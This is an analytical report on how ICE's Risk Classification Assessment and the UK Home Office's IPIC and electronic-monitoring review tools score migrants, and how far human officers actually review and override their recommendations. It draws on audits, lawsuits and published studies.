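An ICE officer fills in the assessment from databases and an interview. The assessment has 178 data fields and adds 15 to 30 minutes to each interview, according to *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. The officer records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy, serious illness or sole care of a child. The software then checks whether detention is mandatory and calculates separate scores for danger to the public and risk of flight.

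Under the original rules, the charge or conviction that brought the person to ICE added between 2 and 7 danger points, depending on its severity. Drunk driving and domestic violence added 7 even without a conviction, and suspected gang membership also added 7. Earlier convictions added points too, usually fewer the older they were. A total of 0 to 4 meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

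In the flight risk score, having no stable address added 2 points, for example, while having a spouse or child with US citizenship subtracted 2. A score of −5 or lower meant low risk, −4 to 1 medium, and 2 or more high, so only people with several ties to the country could get a low rating.

In a hypothetical case, police stop a roofer for driving without a licence. His only earlier conviction, from two years ago, was for the same offence. He entered the country without permission in 2005 and lives with his wife and their daughter, a US citizen, in a house he has owned for years. None of the other scoring factors applies to him.

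| Fact in the roofer's file | 2012 rules | 2014 rules | 2015 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current traffic charge | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier traffic conviction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Danger score | 4 (low) | 4 (medium) | 0 (low) |
| Lives with close family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at the address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Daughter is a US citizen | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Owns property | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Flight score | −5 (low) | −12 (low) | −4 (low) |
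| Recommendation | Release | Supervisor to determine | Release |

The roofer's circumstances are the same in all three columns. His danger rating rose to medium in 2014 because ICE lowered the top of the "low" band from 4 points to 3. It returned to low in 2015 because ICE stopped giving points for ordinary traffic offences, a change that Evans and Koulish think better reflects real danger. Small differences in his circumstances could matter as much. If he had rented his house in 2012, his flight score would have been −4, which was medium, and he would have lost the release recommendation.

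### What the supervisor sees

The officer who completes the assessment can agree or disagree with the recommendation and add comments. The supervisor's screen shows the person's age, citizenship and case status, the danger and flight levels, and the recommendation. Supervisors can open the individual factors but don't have to, so a supervisor could see "medium danger" in the roofer's case without learning that it came from two traffic offences. Supervisors have to write a justification only if they override the recommendation.

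Some factors also need more scrutiny than a label allows. An ICE training manual describes a man who had strong gang connections in his teens but later distanced himself to support his siblings. It instructs officers to score him as a gang member anyway. Under the 2015 rules, gang membership added 9 points, enough by itself for a "high" danger rating and a recommendation of detention without bond.

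Detainees have difficulty correcting any of this. ICE does not give the assessment to them, their lawyers or the immigration judge. Detainees must request a hearing to have a judge review the decision, and Evans and Koulish report that judges had refused bond in about 54% of such hearings since 2001. The secrecy also hid a programming error. The software treated people facing deportation for violating a protection order as mandatory detainees, although Congress had not put them in that group. Evans and Koulish believe that thousands may have received the wrong recommendation as a result.

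### How the override rate fell to 7.6%

Supervisors often overrode the RCA at first, rejecting 25% of its recommendations in February 2013, soon after the national launch. The DHS Office of Inspector General counted 49,861 overrides in 228,095 assessments between July 2012 and December 2013, or 21.9%. The assessments included 41,971 cases in which the software made no recommendation and left the decision to the supervisor. Without those cases, the override rate was about 27%.

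The disagreement mostly favoured detention, as ICE's early figures show.

| Outcome, early 2013 | Software recommended | Supervisors decided |
|---|---|---|
| Detention without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detention with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| No recommendation | 20% | n/a |

Even if supervisors had refused bond in every case that the software left to them, only 67% of people would have been detained without bond. So supervisors must have refused bond against a milder recommendation in at least 9% of all cases. They also released more people than the software recommended, which was fewer than 1%.

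Supervisors made many of these overrides without looking closely at the individual. In the largest group, the software recommended bond for people in fast-track deportation and supervisors refused it. The next largest group involved drunk driving. Under the 2012 rules, the recommended bond was $1,000 for each danger and flight point, so it would be $9,000 for someone with one drunk-driving charge and a flight score of 2. Some field offices set a standard $25,000 bond for such cases, and others detained everyone. Supervisors in those offices were applying a local rule to the whole category, and ICE had told them that the RCA did not replace local bond policy.

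ICE changed the risk score to fit the local rules, rather than the other way around. During 2013 it made the software recommend detention without bond in every fast-track case. In January 2014 it changed the scoring, and headquarters told field offices that this would bring the RCA closer to "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by staff. Headquarters also predicted fewer overrides.

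The 2014 rules raised the severity of most drug possession offences and lowered the thresholds for medium and high danger. They were more lenient in some respects, giving less weight to petty theft and more to family ties. ICE also changed the grid that turns the two risk levels into a recommendation, and changed it again in 2015. The versions below apply to people without a special vulnerability or a ground for mandatory detention. "Bond" means detention with the option of leaving on bond, and "no bond" means detention without that option.

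| Danger | Flight risk | 2012 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | No bond |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
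| High | Medium | Bond | No bond | No bond |
| High | High | Bond | No bond | No bond |

The override rate was 7.6% between January and August 2014. ICE told the Inspector General that the decline from earlier rates was a sign that the tool was improving.

The override rate could fall without any supervisor changing a decision. For example, an office might detain everybody with a recent conviction for cocaine possession, including ten people with strong family ties and nothing else on their records. Under the 2012 rules, each scores 2 for danger, so the software recommends release. The supervisor detains all ten and has to write ten justifications. Under the 2014 rules, each scores 4, which now counts as medium, so the software leaves the decision to the supervisor, who again detains all ten. The office's overrides fall from ten to zero, and the supervisor no longer has to write justifications.

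ICE had rewritten the recommendations to match what supervisors were already doing, so the fall doesn't show that they had come to trust the software or to rubber-stamp it.

Evans and Koulish found no sign in the released files that ICE had adjusted the scores because people the RCA rated low-risk had gone on to abscond or commit crimes. Such evidence would have been a reasonable basis for adjustment. The Inspector General also criticised ICE for not checking how many people absconded after a release recommendation, or how often judges granted bond to people ICE had refused to release. ICE replied that it had never meant the RCA to predict judges' rulings, and that its main aims were consistency, transparency and agreement with agency policy. It added that some overrides were desirable because supervisors needed discretion. The Inspector General was not satisfied, and said ICE seemed to be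 measuring whether recommendations matched "the decisions officers would already make".

### When "flight risk" came to mean a date

In February 2015, ICE rewrote the score to reflect the Obama administration's new priorities for deportation, which put recent arrivals near the top. Entering without permission after 1 January 2014 added 14 points for flight risk, and abusing a visa added 7. Having a lawyer, a work permit or a pending application for legal status no longer counted in a person's favor. ICE also removed most of the points for having absconded before, although that is fairly direct evidence of flight risk.

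If the roofer had arrived in March 2014 instead of 2005, his family and house would still have lowered his flight score by 4 points, but the score would have been 10, which was high. The software would therefore have left his case to a supervisor instead of recommending release. With a medium danger rating as well, he would have faced detention without bond. By then the RCA had stopped recommending bond for anyone.

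Supervisors saw the words "high flight risk" but could not tell from them whether the rating came from a person's conduct or from a political priority. This made the label less useful to a supervisor who wanted to judge the individual, and Evans and Koulish argue that it also made the resulting detention unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court has accepted civil detention of immigrants only as a response to danger or flight. A government is still entitled to decide whom to deport first, and people who arrived recently may well have weaker ties on average.

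### Disagreement that varied with the calendar

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied how ICE staff responded to the RCA in 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. The software went through 19 versions in that time. Because the records include both the recommendation and any dissent, they could track changes in disagreement while the scoring rules stayed the same.

They found that staff disagreed more with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ratings. They called this a "punitive bias" and estimated it with a statistical method that separates differences in the cases from differences in how staff responded. Staff also disagreed more with low danger ratings than with low flight-risk ratings, perhaps because a released person who commits a crime causes more trouble for an officer than one who disappears.

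Dissent also varied with circumstances unrelated to the person being assessed, such as the mix of cases at the local office and the day of the week. It rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 presidential election approached, and the officers' bias towards detention shifted measurably in the days after their union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers often know things that the score leaves out, which could justify some dissent from low ratings but is less likely to explain why dissent increased just before an election.

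The study also found that the override rate halved before the January 2014 rewrite, falling from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, while the same version of the software was in use. Koulish and Calvo suggest that staff and software may have been adapting to each other. Another likely cause is the change to fast-track cases during 2013, which removed the largest source of overrides. In either case, the rewrite probably accounts for only part of the fall from 21.9% to 7.6%, because the higher figure is an average over a period when the rate was already falling.

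Supervisors did not always decide in detained people's favour when the software allowed it. In its first years, the RCA did not recommend detention for anyone with a special vulnerability unless detention was mandatory or the person had returned after deportation. Early results show that ICE still detained 63% of vulnerable people whom it was not legally required to hold.

### Removing the release recommendation

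On 5 June 2017, ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release for anyone. The Department of Homeland Security said this brought the RCA into line with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement, in a statement included in Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). The software could still refer a case to a supervisor, so the article's description of a system that always gave the same answer is a slight exaggeration.

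In a 2018 letter, ICE repeated its spokesman Matthew Bourke's remark that staff could override the software. According to VICE's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, ICE also said that the RCA could still make recommendations about bond. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2015 rules that Evans and Koulish obtained.

The change offers a good test of whether supervisors who could override the software made their own decisions. If they had been judging each case for themselves, removing one of the software's possible recommendations should have made little difference to the number of people they released. Hausman (2025) tested this with ICE's records in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*.

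Hausman looked for a sudden change in the release rate on the date the software changed, a method known as a regression discontinuity in time. Comparing all of 2016 with all of 2018 would have mixed the software's effect with changes in whom ICE arrested and in the political climate. People whom ICE arrested in late May 2017 should have been much like those it arrested in mid-June, so if the release rate dropped abruptly between them, the new software is the most likely reason. If attitudes had hardened gradually after Trump took office in January, the rate would have fallen gradually too.

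The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. For every 1,000 decisions, roughly 50 more people stayed in detention.

On the same day, ICE also changed the flight-risk scoring and made the software refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Together, the changes led the RCA to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman cannot separate the effect of the new flight scores from that of the new recommendations. If headquarters had told officers that day to release fewer people, the estimate would also include the effect of that instruction. But it is much stronger evidence than the Reuters finding, which Evans and Koulish cite, that detention of people without criminal records tripled after the change. A count like that can rise simply because ICE arrests more people.

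Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often after the change, even though the software now recommended detention for many people it would previously have released or referred. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release people, so this second layer of review cancelled some of the corrections officers had made.

Automation bias is an incomplete explanation for this pattern. Before June 2017, officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. People who trusted the software would have followed both. Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers virtually never override a recommendation to detain, and cites research on criminal courts where judges overrode such recommendations more than half the time. He suggests that ICE officers may behave differently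 because they lack a judge's independence and answer to the managers who set the policy.

The recommendation probably mattered because it affected how easy and safe it was for an officer to release someone. When the software recommended release, an officer who agreed did not have to justify the decision and could point to the official score if something went wrong. After June 2017, ICE officers could still release people, but they had to explain the decision in writing and get approval from a supervisor who knew what headquarters wanted. Hausman concludes that an agency can change policy by altering its software, and argues that such changes should be as transparent as any other policy.

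Evidence from a longer period is consistent with this. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, analysed several sets of RCA records and found that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly every migrant without bond, whatever their risk level. They blame both the changes to the software and officers' preference for detention. These causes are hard to separate over several years because each influenced the other. Officers had begun to disagree with the software's recommendations in February 2017, so when ICE changed the software that June, it was partly adopting what they were already doing, much as it had in 2014.

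### The New York lawsuit

The change led the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, to bring a class action in 2020, *Velesaca v. Decker*. They calculated from ICE's data that before June 2017 its New York office released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk, and afterwards under 3%. These figures show a much larger change than Hausman's because they cover only low-risk people in one office, whereas his cover all kinds of decisions nationwide.

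The claimants argued that the office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing nobody, although the law entitled each person to an individual decision. ICE denied this and said its officers still considered every case. The officers' power to override the software's recommendation was important to this defence because it allowed ICE to say that the software decided nothing. But ICE released almost none of the people it considered low-risk, which was hard to explain as the result of thousands of separate judgements. In 2020, a federal judge found that the claimants were likely to win and ordered the office to stop applying a no-release policy while the case continued.

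Research on the same region supports the claimants' view. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* found that officers in the New York City area subjected low-risk immigrants to blanket detention, even though the RCA was meant to discourage detaining them.

### What is left for an officer to decide

ICE kept using the RCA under President Biden, though unevenly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 Inspector General's report, which found that ICE had failed to assess 33% of detainees in the 2023 fiscal year and 43% the year before. The New York office completed all its assessments and the Denver office about a quarter. Officers in Houston said each office could "do things their way". The office that oversaw the process had closed in January 2017, and nobody had taken over its work.

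Across the two years, the RCA recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3.5%. About 338,000 assessments were completed, based on the total number of detainees minus the missed assessments. The two counts can't cover exactly the same people, because there were slightly more recommendations than assessments, but they suggest that the software was still recommending detention for almost everyone. A recommendation that hardly ever varies doesn't help a supervisor tell a dangerous person from a harmless one.

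The Inspector General was mainly worried about the releases. In a sample of 266, officers and supervisors had not given sufficient reasons for 190. That criticism is fair, especially as 328 of the 11,754 people released had a "high" danger rating. Another rating, for flight risk, was "high" for 11,608 of them, but it means little if nearly everybody gets a "high" rating. The published summary gives no corresponding figure for harmless people whom ICE detained on the software's recommendation. ICE promised formal guidance on when to use the RCA and how to justify decisions, and the Inspector General has since closed the related recommendation.

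For many people the score no longer affects the outcome, because the law or ICE's reading of it requires detention. This was already a problem in the RCA's early days. The American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* reports that in a sample from Maryland, ICE had rated 76% of those in mandatory detention for past crimes as less than a high danger to the public.

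Mandatory detention expanded in 2025. In January, Congress passed the Laken Riley Act, which extends it to certain people without legal status who have been arrested for theft, shoplifting or some other offences, even without a conviction. In July, ICE told its staff that people who had entered the country without permission were also subject to mandatory detention, however long they had lived there. ICE could release them only through parole, which is discretionary, temporary permission to be in the country. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets precedents for immigration judges, adopted a similar interpretation in September, but many federal judges rejected it.

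Under ICE's interpretation, the roofer would stay in detention even with the lowest possible scores, because he crossed the border without permission in 2005. A supervisor who read his whole file and thought him harmless could not release him by overriding the RCA.

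## The UK Home Office's tools for immigration enforcement and GPS tagging

ICE's software recommended an outcome for each person, but a rating can also affect people just by determining how closely an officer examines their case. The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, used to sort visa applications this way with software it called a "streaming tool". *Deported by algorithm*, a fundraising appeal by the technology campaign group Foxglove and the migrants' charity JCWI, describes a fast lane for green applications, a slow lane for yellow (or amber) ones and full scrutiny for red ones.

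Such ratings can reinforce themselves even if officers make every final decision and refuse nobody wrongly. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two countries apply for visas, and that 50 in each group have submitted a false document. The software rates the first group red, so officers check it closely and find 40 of the 50. It rates the second group green, so officers check it less closely and find only 10. The refusal rates are 4% and 1%, so the first country appears to be four times as risky. If the Home Office uses past refusals to set the next ratings, the first country will stay red. Unlike in the ETIAS example, every refusal here is correct, and the distortion comes from the 40 false documents that officers missed in the green group. The Home Office could detect the distortion by giving a random sample of applicants from both countries the same full check.

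Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* says that the tool discriminated between nationalities and that the Home Office agreed to withdraw it under threat of litigation. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, so no court ruled on whether the officers' final say made the ratings lawful.

The Home Office kept a similar design for marriages. *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, describes software that rated couples red if officials should investigate them and green if not. Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian people received red ratings much more often than some other nationalities. Officials did not investigate green couples, so they had little chance of learning which green ratings were wrong. The Home Office replaced that software after the charity threatened legal action, but *Automated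 Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, still lists red and green marriage flags among the tools the Home Office uses or is testing.

### One removal case on a caseworker's screen

The Home Office has a broader tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), for people who may be liable to detention or removal. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from redacted training guides that the Home Office released under freedom of information law. The fullest account of these guides is *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator by Privacy International, a London campaign group.

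The Home Office piloted IPIC in 2016 and has extended it since 2019. It applies fixed "business rules" and doesn't use machine learning. Each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions and recommends a next step for those who remain. The rules can use records such as nationality, health, convictions, past detention and associates. Some recommend cases for removal work, for tracing people who have absconded, or for sharing with bodies such as the health service, which may then charge for treatment. The Home Office has told the borders inspectorate that another set of rules covers detaining people when they report to an immigration centre.

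A manager chooses the type of action, assigns caseworkers to it and can filter the queue, for example by age or nationality. Suppose IPIC recommends a man for removal work because his asylum claim has failed. The caseworker's screen has tabs for his personal details, documentation, reporting status, barriers, harm, family status and vulnerability. A "barrier" is an obstacle to removal, such as an undecided human rights claim. The Home Office also instructs the caseworker to check its two main casework databases before deciding whether the recommendation is appropriate.

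The caseworker then has three options.

| | Accept | Reject | Put on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason required in IPIC | None | One from a drop-down menu | One from a drop-down menu |
| Work that follows | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other records so that IPIC doesn't recommend the man again | Return later to accept or reject |
| Time to change the decision | 5 days | 20 days | Until the caseworker accepts or rejects |

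A caseworker who wants to reject a recommendation gets a menu of reasons and an optional box for a written explanation. The Home Office redacted all the reasons on the menu except "reason not listed".

Privacy International worries that officials with backlogs will rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting them is much less work. The menu adds only seconds, but the difference in reading time matters more. Suppose the man's solicitor made a new human rights claim last week, and it appears in one of the databases but not yet under "barriers". A caseworker who spends 15 minutes on the databases will find the claim and reject the recommendation, while one who spends a minute on the tabs will accept it. Without the new claim, both caseworkers would have accepted, and their decisions would look identical in IPIC.

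ICE also required reasons only for disagreement, whereas ETIAS officers will have to record them for every decision. Requiring IPIC caseworkers to note one fact that supports each acceptance would take them some time, but it would give an auditor something to compare with the file.

The Home Office asks caseworkers why they reject recommendations so that it can find faults in its rules and data, which is sensible. If 40 caseworkers reject recommendations because of the same missing record, somebody can fix the problem. But the Home Office's evaluation of the IPIC pilot found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and recommended changing the menu. When a caseworker selects that answer and leaves the box empty, the Home Office knows that something was wrong but not what. Reasons for rejections also don't reveal the mistaken recommendations that caseworkers accept.

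Officials have four times as long to turn a rejection into an acceptance as to do the reverse. Privacy International argues that these unequal time limits discourage proper scrutiny. But there may be a practical reason for the difference, because barriers to removal can disappear within a few weeks, whereas colleagues may need to start work promptly on an accepted case. In the example, the short limit still means that a caseworker who notices the man's new claim on the sixth day can no longer correct the acceptance in IPIC and must stop the action in another system.

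### What caseworkers know about how to judge

The disclosed guides contain little advice on how to weigh one fact against another. When the recommendation is that someone report to the authorities digitally, the only specific instruction is to check that the personal details are correct. Caseworkers accept recommended referrals to other government bodies if the case details are correct. Like the ETIAS Central Unit's check, these checks can catch a wrong date of birth but don't test whether the action is appropriate.

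Detention requires much more judgement. Officials must estimate how soon they could remove the person, and consider the danger to the public and any evidence of vulnerability. The law firm Duncan Lewis searched its clients' Home Office files for traces of IPIC and found some rejected recommendations, so caseworkers do not accept everything. Privacy International thinks these rejections suggest superficial review because they involved clear-cut obstacles, such as a missing travel document. That is possible, but careful caseworkers would also find obvious mistakes most often. A handful of files from one firm can't show how many doubtful cases other caseworkers let through.

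Referrals to other bodies have the most extensive checks, partly because of the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office treated long-settled Commonwealth migrants as if they were in the country unlawfully. In April 2018 it suspended the sanctions that these referrals can lead to, and it resumed them three months later. Managers told inspectors about a "triple lock": the business rules select cases, staff check a sample of 100 a month, and staff then check each match by hand before another department considers a sanction.

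A monthly sample of 100 cases usually reveals common errors. If 2% of cases are wrong, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.5% are wrong, the chance falls to 39%, although that rate would still mean 50 wrongly selected people in every 10,000. The sample also helps only if the staff who check it can recognise a mistake, and there is no sign that they have better information than the first caseworker.

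Managers must alert the team responsible for the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Frequent rejections are a good reason to examine a rule. The complaint contains no mention of a similar alert for unusually frequent acceptances, which may be a sign that caseworkers have stopped reading.

### The Home Office's defence of IPIC

The Home Office says that critics misunderstand what IPIC does. According to its account, reproduced in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), IPIC only helps staff find the case they should work on next, so that they spend less time searching through records. Accepting a recommendation does not itself trigger any action, because someone still has to enter the action in the main casework system. The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations, sets no targets for acceptances or rejections,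 and tests a random sample of IPIC's data and rules every year.

A removal involves several later steps, including serving notice, checking for barriers, confirming that the person is fit to fly and obtaining authorisation. If officials reassess the case at those stages, carelessly accepting a recommendation may delay the Home Office without harming the migrant. Privacy International accepts that IPIC does not, strictly speaking, make removal decisions or set bail conditions. The protection for the migrant therefore depends on whether later officials do reassess the case. If they assume that the colleague who accepted the recommendation has already checked it, three people may handle the file without any of them assessing it.

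Prioritising can also be unfair even when every case selected is valid. Suppose that 5,000 people are liable to removal and the Home Office has staff to pursue 500. IPIC selects the 500, and caseworkers correctly find that each of them is eligible. The selection could still be unfair, for example if a filter has picked people of one nationality without good reason. Caseworkers could not correct this by rejecting cases, because each case is valid and they never see the other 4,500. The Home Office's equality assessment mentions using the filters to find people for charter flights, where selecting by nationality makes practical sense because the flight goes to a particular country. For other kinds of enforcement, someone would have to review the filter itself to check whether selecting by nationality was justified.

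In November 2024 the Information Commissioner, who heads the regulator (the ICO), accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC. He had read the unredacted material, which gives his view some weight. But he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of it, so he did not need to examine how caseworkers behaved. Privacy International says he treated its data protection arguments as largely irrelevant to a freedom of information case.

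In its decision, the ICO accepted that IPIC involves no profiling. But Privacy International reports that the Home Office acknowledged in its own March 2023 impact assessment that IPIC does involve profiling and could have legal or similarly significant effects.

### The missing acceptance rate

The Home Office has not published how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations. Its pilot evaluation mentions an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems but gives no figure. An acceptance rate, like an override rate, means little unless we know whether the decisions were right.

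The Home Office probably has the data for a better answer. Managers can produce reports on IPIC activity over a week, a month or six months, and the department keeps each recommendation for at least five years. It could take 300 old acceptances and 300 old rejections, hide the outcomes, and ask experienced caseworkers to judge the cases from the full files. If they disagreed with 3% of the rejections and 20% of the acceptances, the original review would be harming migrants by accepting too many bad recommendations.

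The Home Office refuses to release much about IPIC because migrants might use the information to make themselves a low priority. The concern has some merit, since a person who knew exactly which facts counted as a barrier might invent one. But it doesn't apply to figures on how often officers accept IPIC's recommendations, which migrants couldn't use to avoid selection.

### How a harm score became a period on a tag

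The Home Office used a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), on people already under GPS surveillance. The department must electronically monitor anyone on immigration bail who faces deportation, unless this would be impractical or breach the person's human rights. Most of these people have served a criminal sentence. Someone on an ankle tag may later move to a handheld device the size of a large smartphone, which also tracks its user round the clock and requires several fingerprint scans a day.

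Officials must review the monitoring at least every three months. From November 2022, a caseworker did this by entering the person's reference number in a form. The form filled in the person's name, gender and sentence, which the caseworker checked, and the software added a harm score based on the offence. For example, illegal entry counts as low harm, theft as medium and false imprisonment as very high.

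The scores run up to 600 and fall into five tiers, with tier 1 for the greatest harm and tier 5 for scores up to about 150. Each tier has a minimum period on an ankle tag and another on a handheld device. The Home Office publishes the tiers but not how the scores are calculated.

The caseworker then answered questions about vulnerability. If there was good evidence that something such as a health problem justified a change of device, and a sufficiently senior official had requested the change, the form skipped to a recommendation. Otherwise, the caseworker answered questions about missed appointments, flat batteries, attempts to damage the tag and new convictions, and then about imminent removal and other serious risks. The form recommended keeping the ankle tag if the result was red and moving to the handheld device if it was green.

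For example, a man with a six-year sentence and a score of 420 is in tier 2, where his minimum periods are 12 months on an ankle tag and then 30 months on a handheld device. Even if he keeps every appointment and charges the tag every night, the result is red at his three-, six- and nine-month reviews because the minimum period has not passed. It can turn green after a year. The second period then brings his monitoring to 42 months, and the tool could not have recommended ending it at any of the 14 quarterly reviews in that time.

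The Home Office calls these periods indicative, partly because the exact length depends on the score within the tier. Poor compliance could also lengthen them. Strong evidence of vulnerability might have shortened the man's time on the ankle tag, but it is unclear whether that route also waived the minimum period.

Suppose the caseworker knows the details of his offence and thinks his harm score of 420 exaggerates the danger. The caseworker could correct the record if it gave the wrong sentence, but the disclosed training material describes no human review of the harm score. The score was the most important part of the recommendation, and it was already fixed by the time the caseworker saw the recommendation. The caseworker's only task at that point was to check that the minimum period had passed before approving a change of device.

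The compliance questions could also cause problems. If a tag sent no data for more than seven days "without mitigation", the tool treated the wearer as non-compliant, whatever the tier. The Home Office also set limits on missed appointments and flat batteries for each tier, but did not publish them. A caseworker could allow for a faulty tag if somebody reported the fault, but wearers who didn't know the limits had less reason to report it in time. Faults were common enough for this to matter. Inspectors found that the contractor had to recall 907 devices in one month because of a charging defect, a figure that covers the whole government tagging contract.

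### What officers could do beyond red and green

Caseworkers were told in the training material to consider whether the person still needed monitoring at all, but the tool gave them little help with this. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists prepared review forms for keeping the ankle tag, staying on the handheld device and moving from the tag to the device, but none for ending monitoring.

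The software also supplied the officer's reasoning. When it recommended a handheld device, the form included the sentence "I have decided it is proportionate for X to be transitioned". An inspector reading this later could not tell whether the caseworker had weighed the man's circumstances or accepted the standard text. Written reasons are almost worthless as evidence of human judgement when the wording is prepared in advance, though such wording saves time and is harmless in a routine letter.

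Caseworkers also needed more approval to be lenient. An authorising officer had to agree before a caseworker could move someone from an ankle tag to a handheld device, and could send the case back. When a caseworker kept the ankle tag, quality control appears to have involved only a report with feedback.

The Home Office has released the results of quarterly reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, a period when it says it used the tool in every case.

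| Result | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle tag kept | 1,542 | 87.2% |
| Moved to a handheld device | 210 | 11.9% |
| Monitoring ended | 16 | 0.9% |

Privacy International treats the 0.9% as evidence of defective oversight. It also says that caseworkers had no way in practice to consider ending monitoring, which is too strong. If the Home Office did use the tool every time, then officials reached a result that the tool could not recommend in 16 cases, so they had some discretion, though they rarely used it.

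The table omits the software's recommendations, so the override rate can't be calculated from it. If the software issued 210 green results and officials followed them all, they overrode it only in the 16 cases where monitoring ended. If it issued 400 and officials refused 190, they overrode it in nearly 12% of reviews, mostly to keep people on the ankle tag. No one outside the Home Office knows how many people should have come off monitoring either. The law requires monitoring in most deportation cases, so a careful reviewer would also have kept many people on a tag.

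If the Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2023, comparing reviews from just before and just after that date would help show whether the tool itself kept people on monitoring. Hausman made this kind of comparison for ICE's software.

### Whether the Home Office still uses the EMRT

The evidence on this conflicts. The Home Office told Duncan Lewis in April 2024 that staff were carrying out reviews manually. In September 2024 it told Privacy International that it had dropped the EMRT in August 2023, for lack of evidence that the tool made the work more efficient, and had not replaced it.

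But in May 2024 the Home Office wrote to another law firm, Wilson Solicitors, about a client it had moved to a handheld device. It said that officials had entered his details into "a support tool" during a scheduled review, and that the tool used automated business rules to recommend a decision. Privacy International dates that recommendation to 2024, but the public version of its complaint redacts the date of the review, so outsiders cannot check whether the review took place after the supposed withdrawal.

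The June 2025 version of the Home Office's bail policy still told decision-makers that they "may have access" to such a tool. It also mentioned a recommendation to use no device, which the EMRT could not make. This could be old text that nobody removed, or it could be meant to allow for a successor. In 2022 the Home Office called the EMRT an interim solution and planned to move the work to IPIC.

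Routine use probably ended in August 2023, since the Home Office has said so repeatedly and has given an unflattering reason. If the 2024 date is right, the Wilson letter is good evidence of at least one exception. The Home Office could settle the matter by stating when any software last made a recommendation in a review.

### The complaint and what has followed

Privacy International announced its complaint against both tools on 18 August 2025 in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The group wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using the tools, or at least to make them comply with the law. It argues that some outputs, especially the harm score, amount to solely automated decisions, and that the tools would also breach the revised rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

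The argument is stronger for the harm score than for IPIC. An IPIC caseworker can reject any recommendation, so the case against IPIC depends on how caseworkers use that power, and there is very little evidence about that. Under the Home Office's training material, the reviewer has no power to change the harm score's result. An official who followed the instructions would not have moved anyone off an ankle tag before the minimum period had passed, even if, as the Home Office might argue, the score only fed into a recommendation that the official could reject.

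The complaint also objects that the Home Office tells people nothing about IPIC. The department's general privacy notice states that a trained officer will always take "complex or adverse decisions", and the notice for tag wearers stated that no automated decision-making took place. Migrants who don't know that a tool has selected them cannot point out errors in its data, so the caseworker may be the only person able to notice those errors.

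Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the Commissioner was looking into the complaint. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still listed no outcome in May 2026. The group's earlier complaint, about a pilot that GPS-tagged up to 600 migrants, took about 19 months to produce a result. In March 2024 the ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice and a warning because the Home Office had not properly assessed how far the tracking intruded on people's privacy.

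In October 2026, Chiusi listed IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was using or testing, and called it opaque. This is recent evidence that IPIC remains part of the system, but it doesn't show how carefully caseworkers review its recommendations. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* notes that the Home Office often cited national security when limiting its answers to freedom of information requests.

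On 25 November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, the border watchlist system Helios, which the department had introduced in October 2024. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) explains that inaccurate records had led officers to detain people wrongly for extra checks. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Helios users who spotted an error could not amend the record and had to report it to whoever owned the original data, but the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to do so.

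It also told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system for border officers in October 2025, a year after the launch. Until then, an officer could recognise a traveller as harmless and let her through, but the same record could lead to her being stopped again on her next trip.

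## Face recognition matches checked by police and immigration officers

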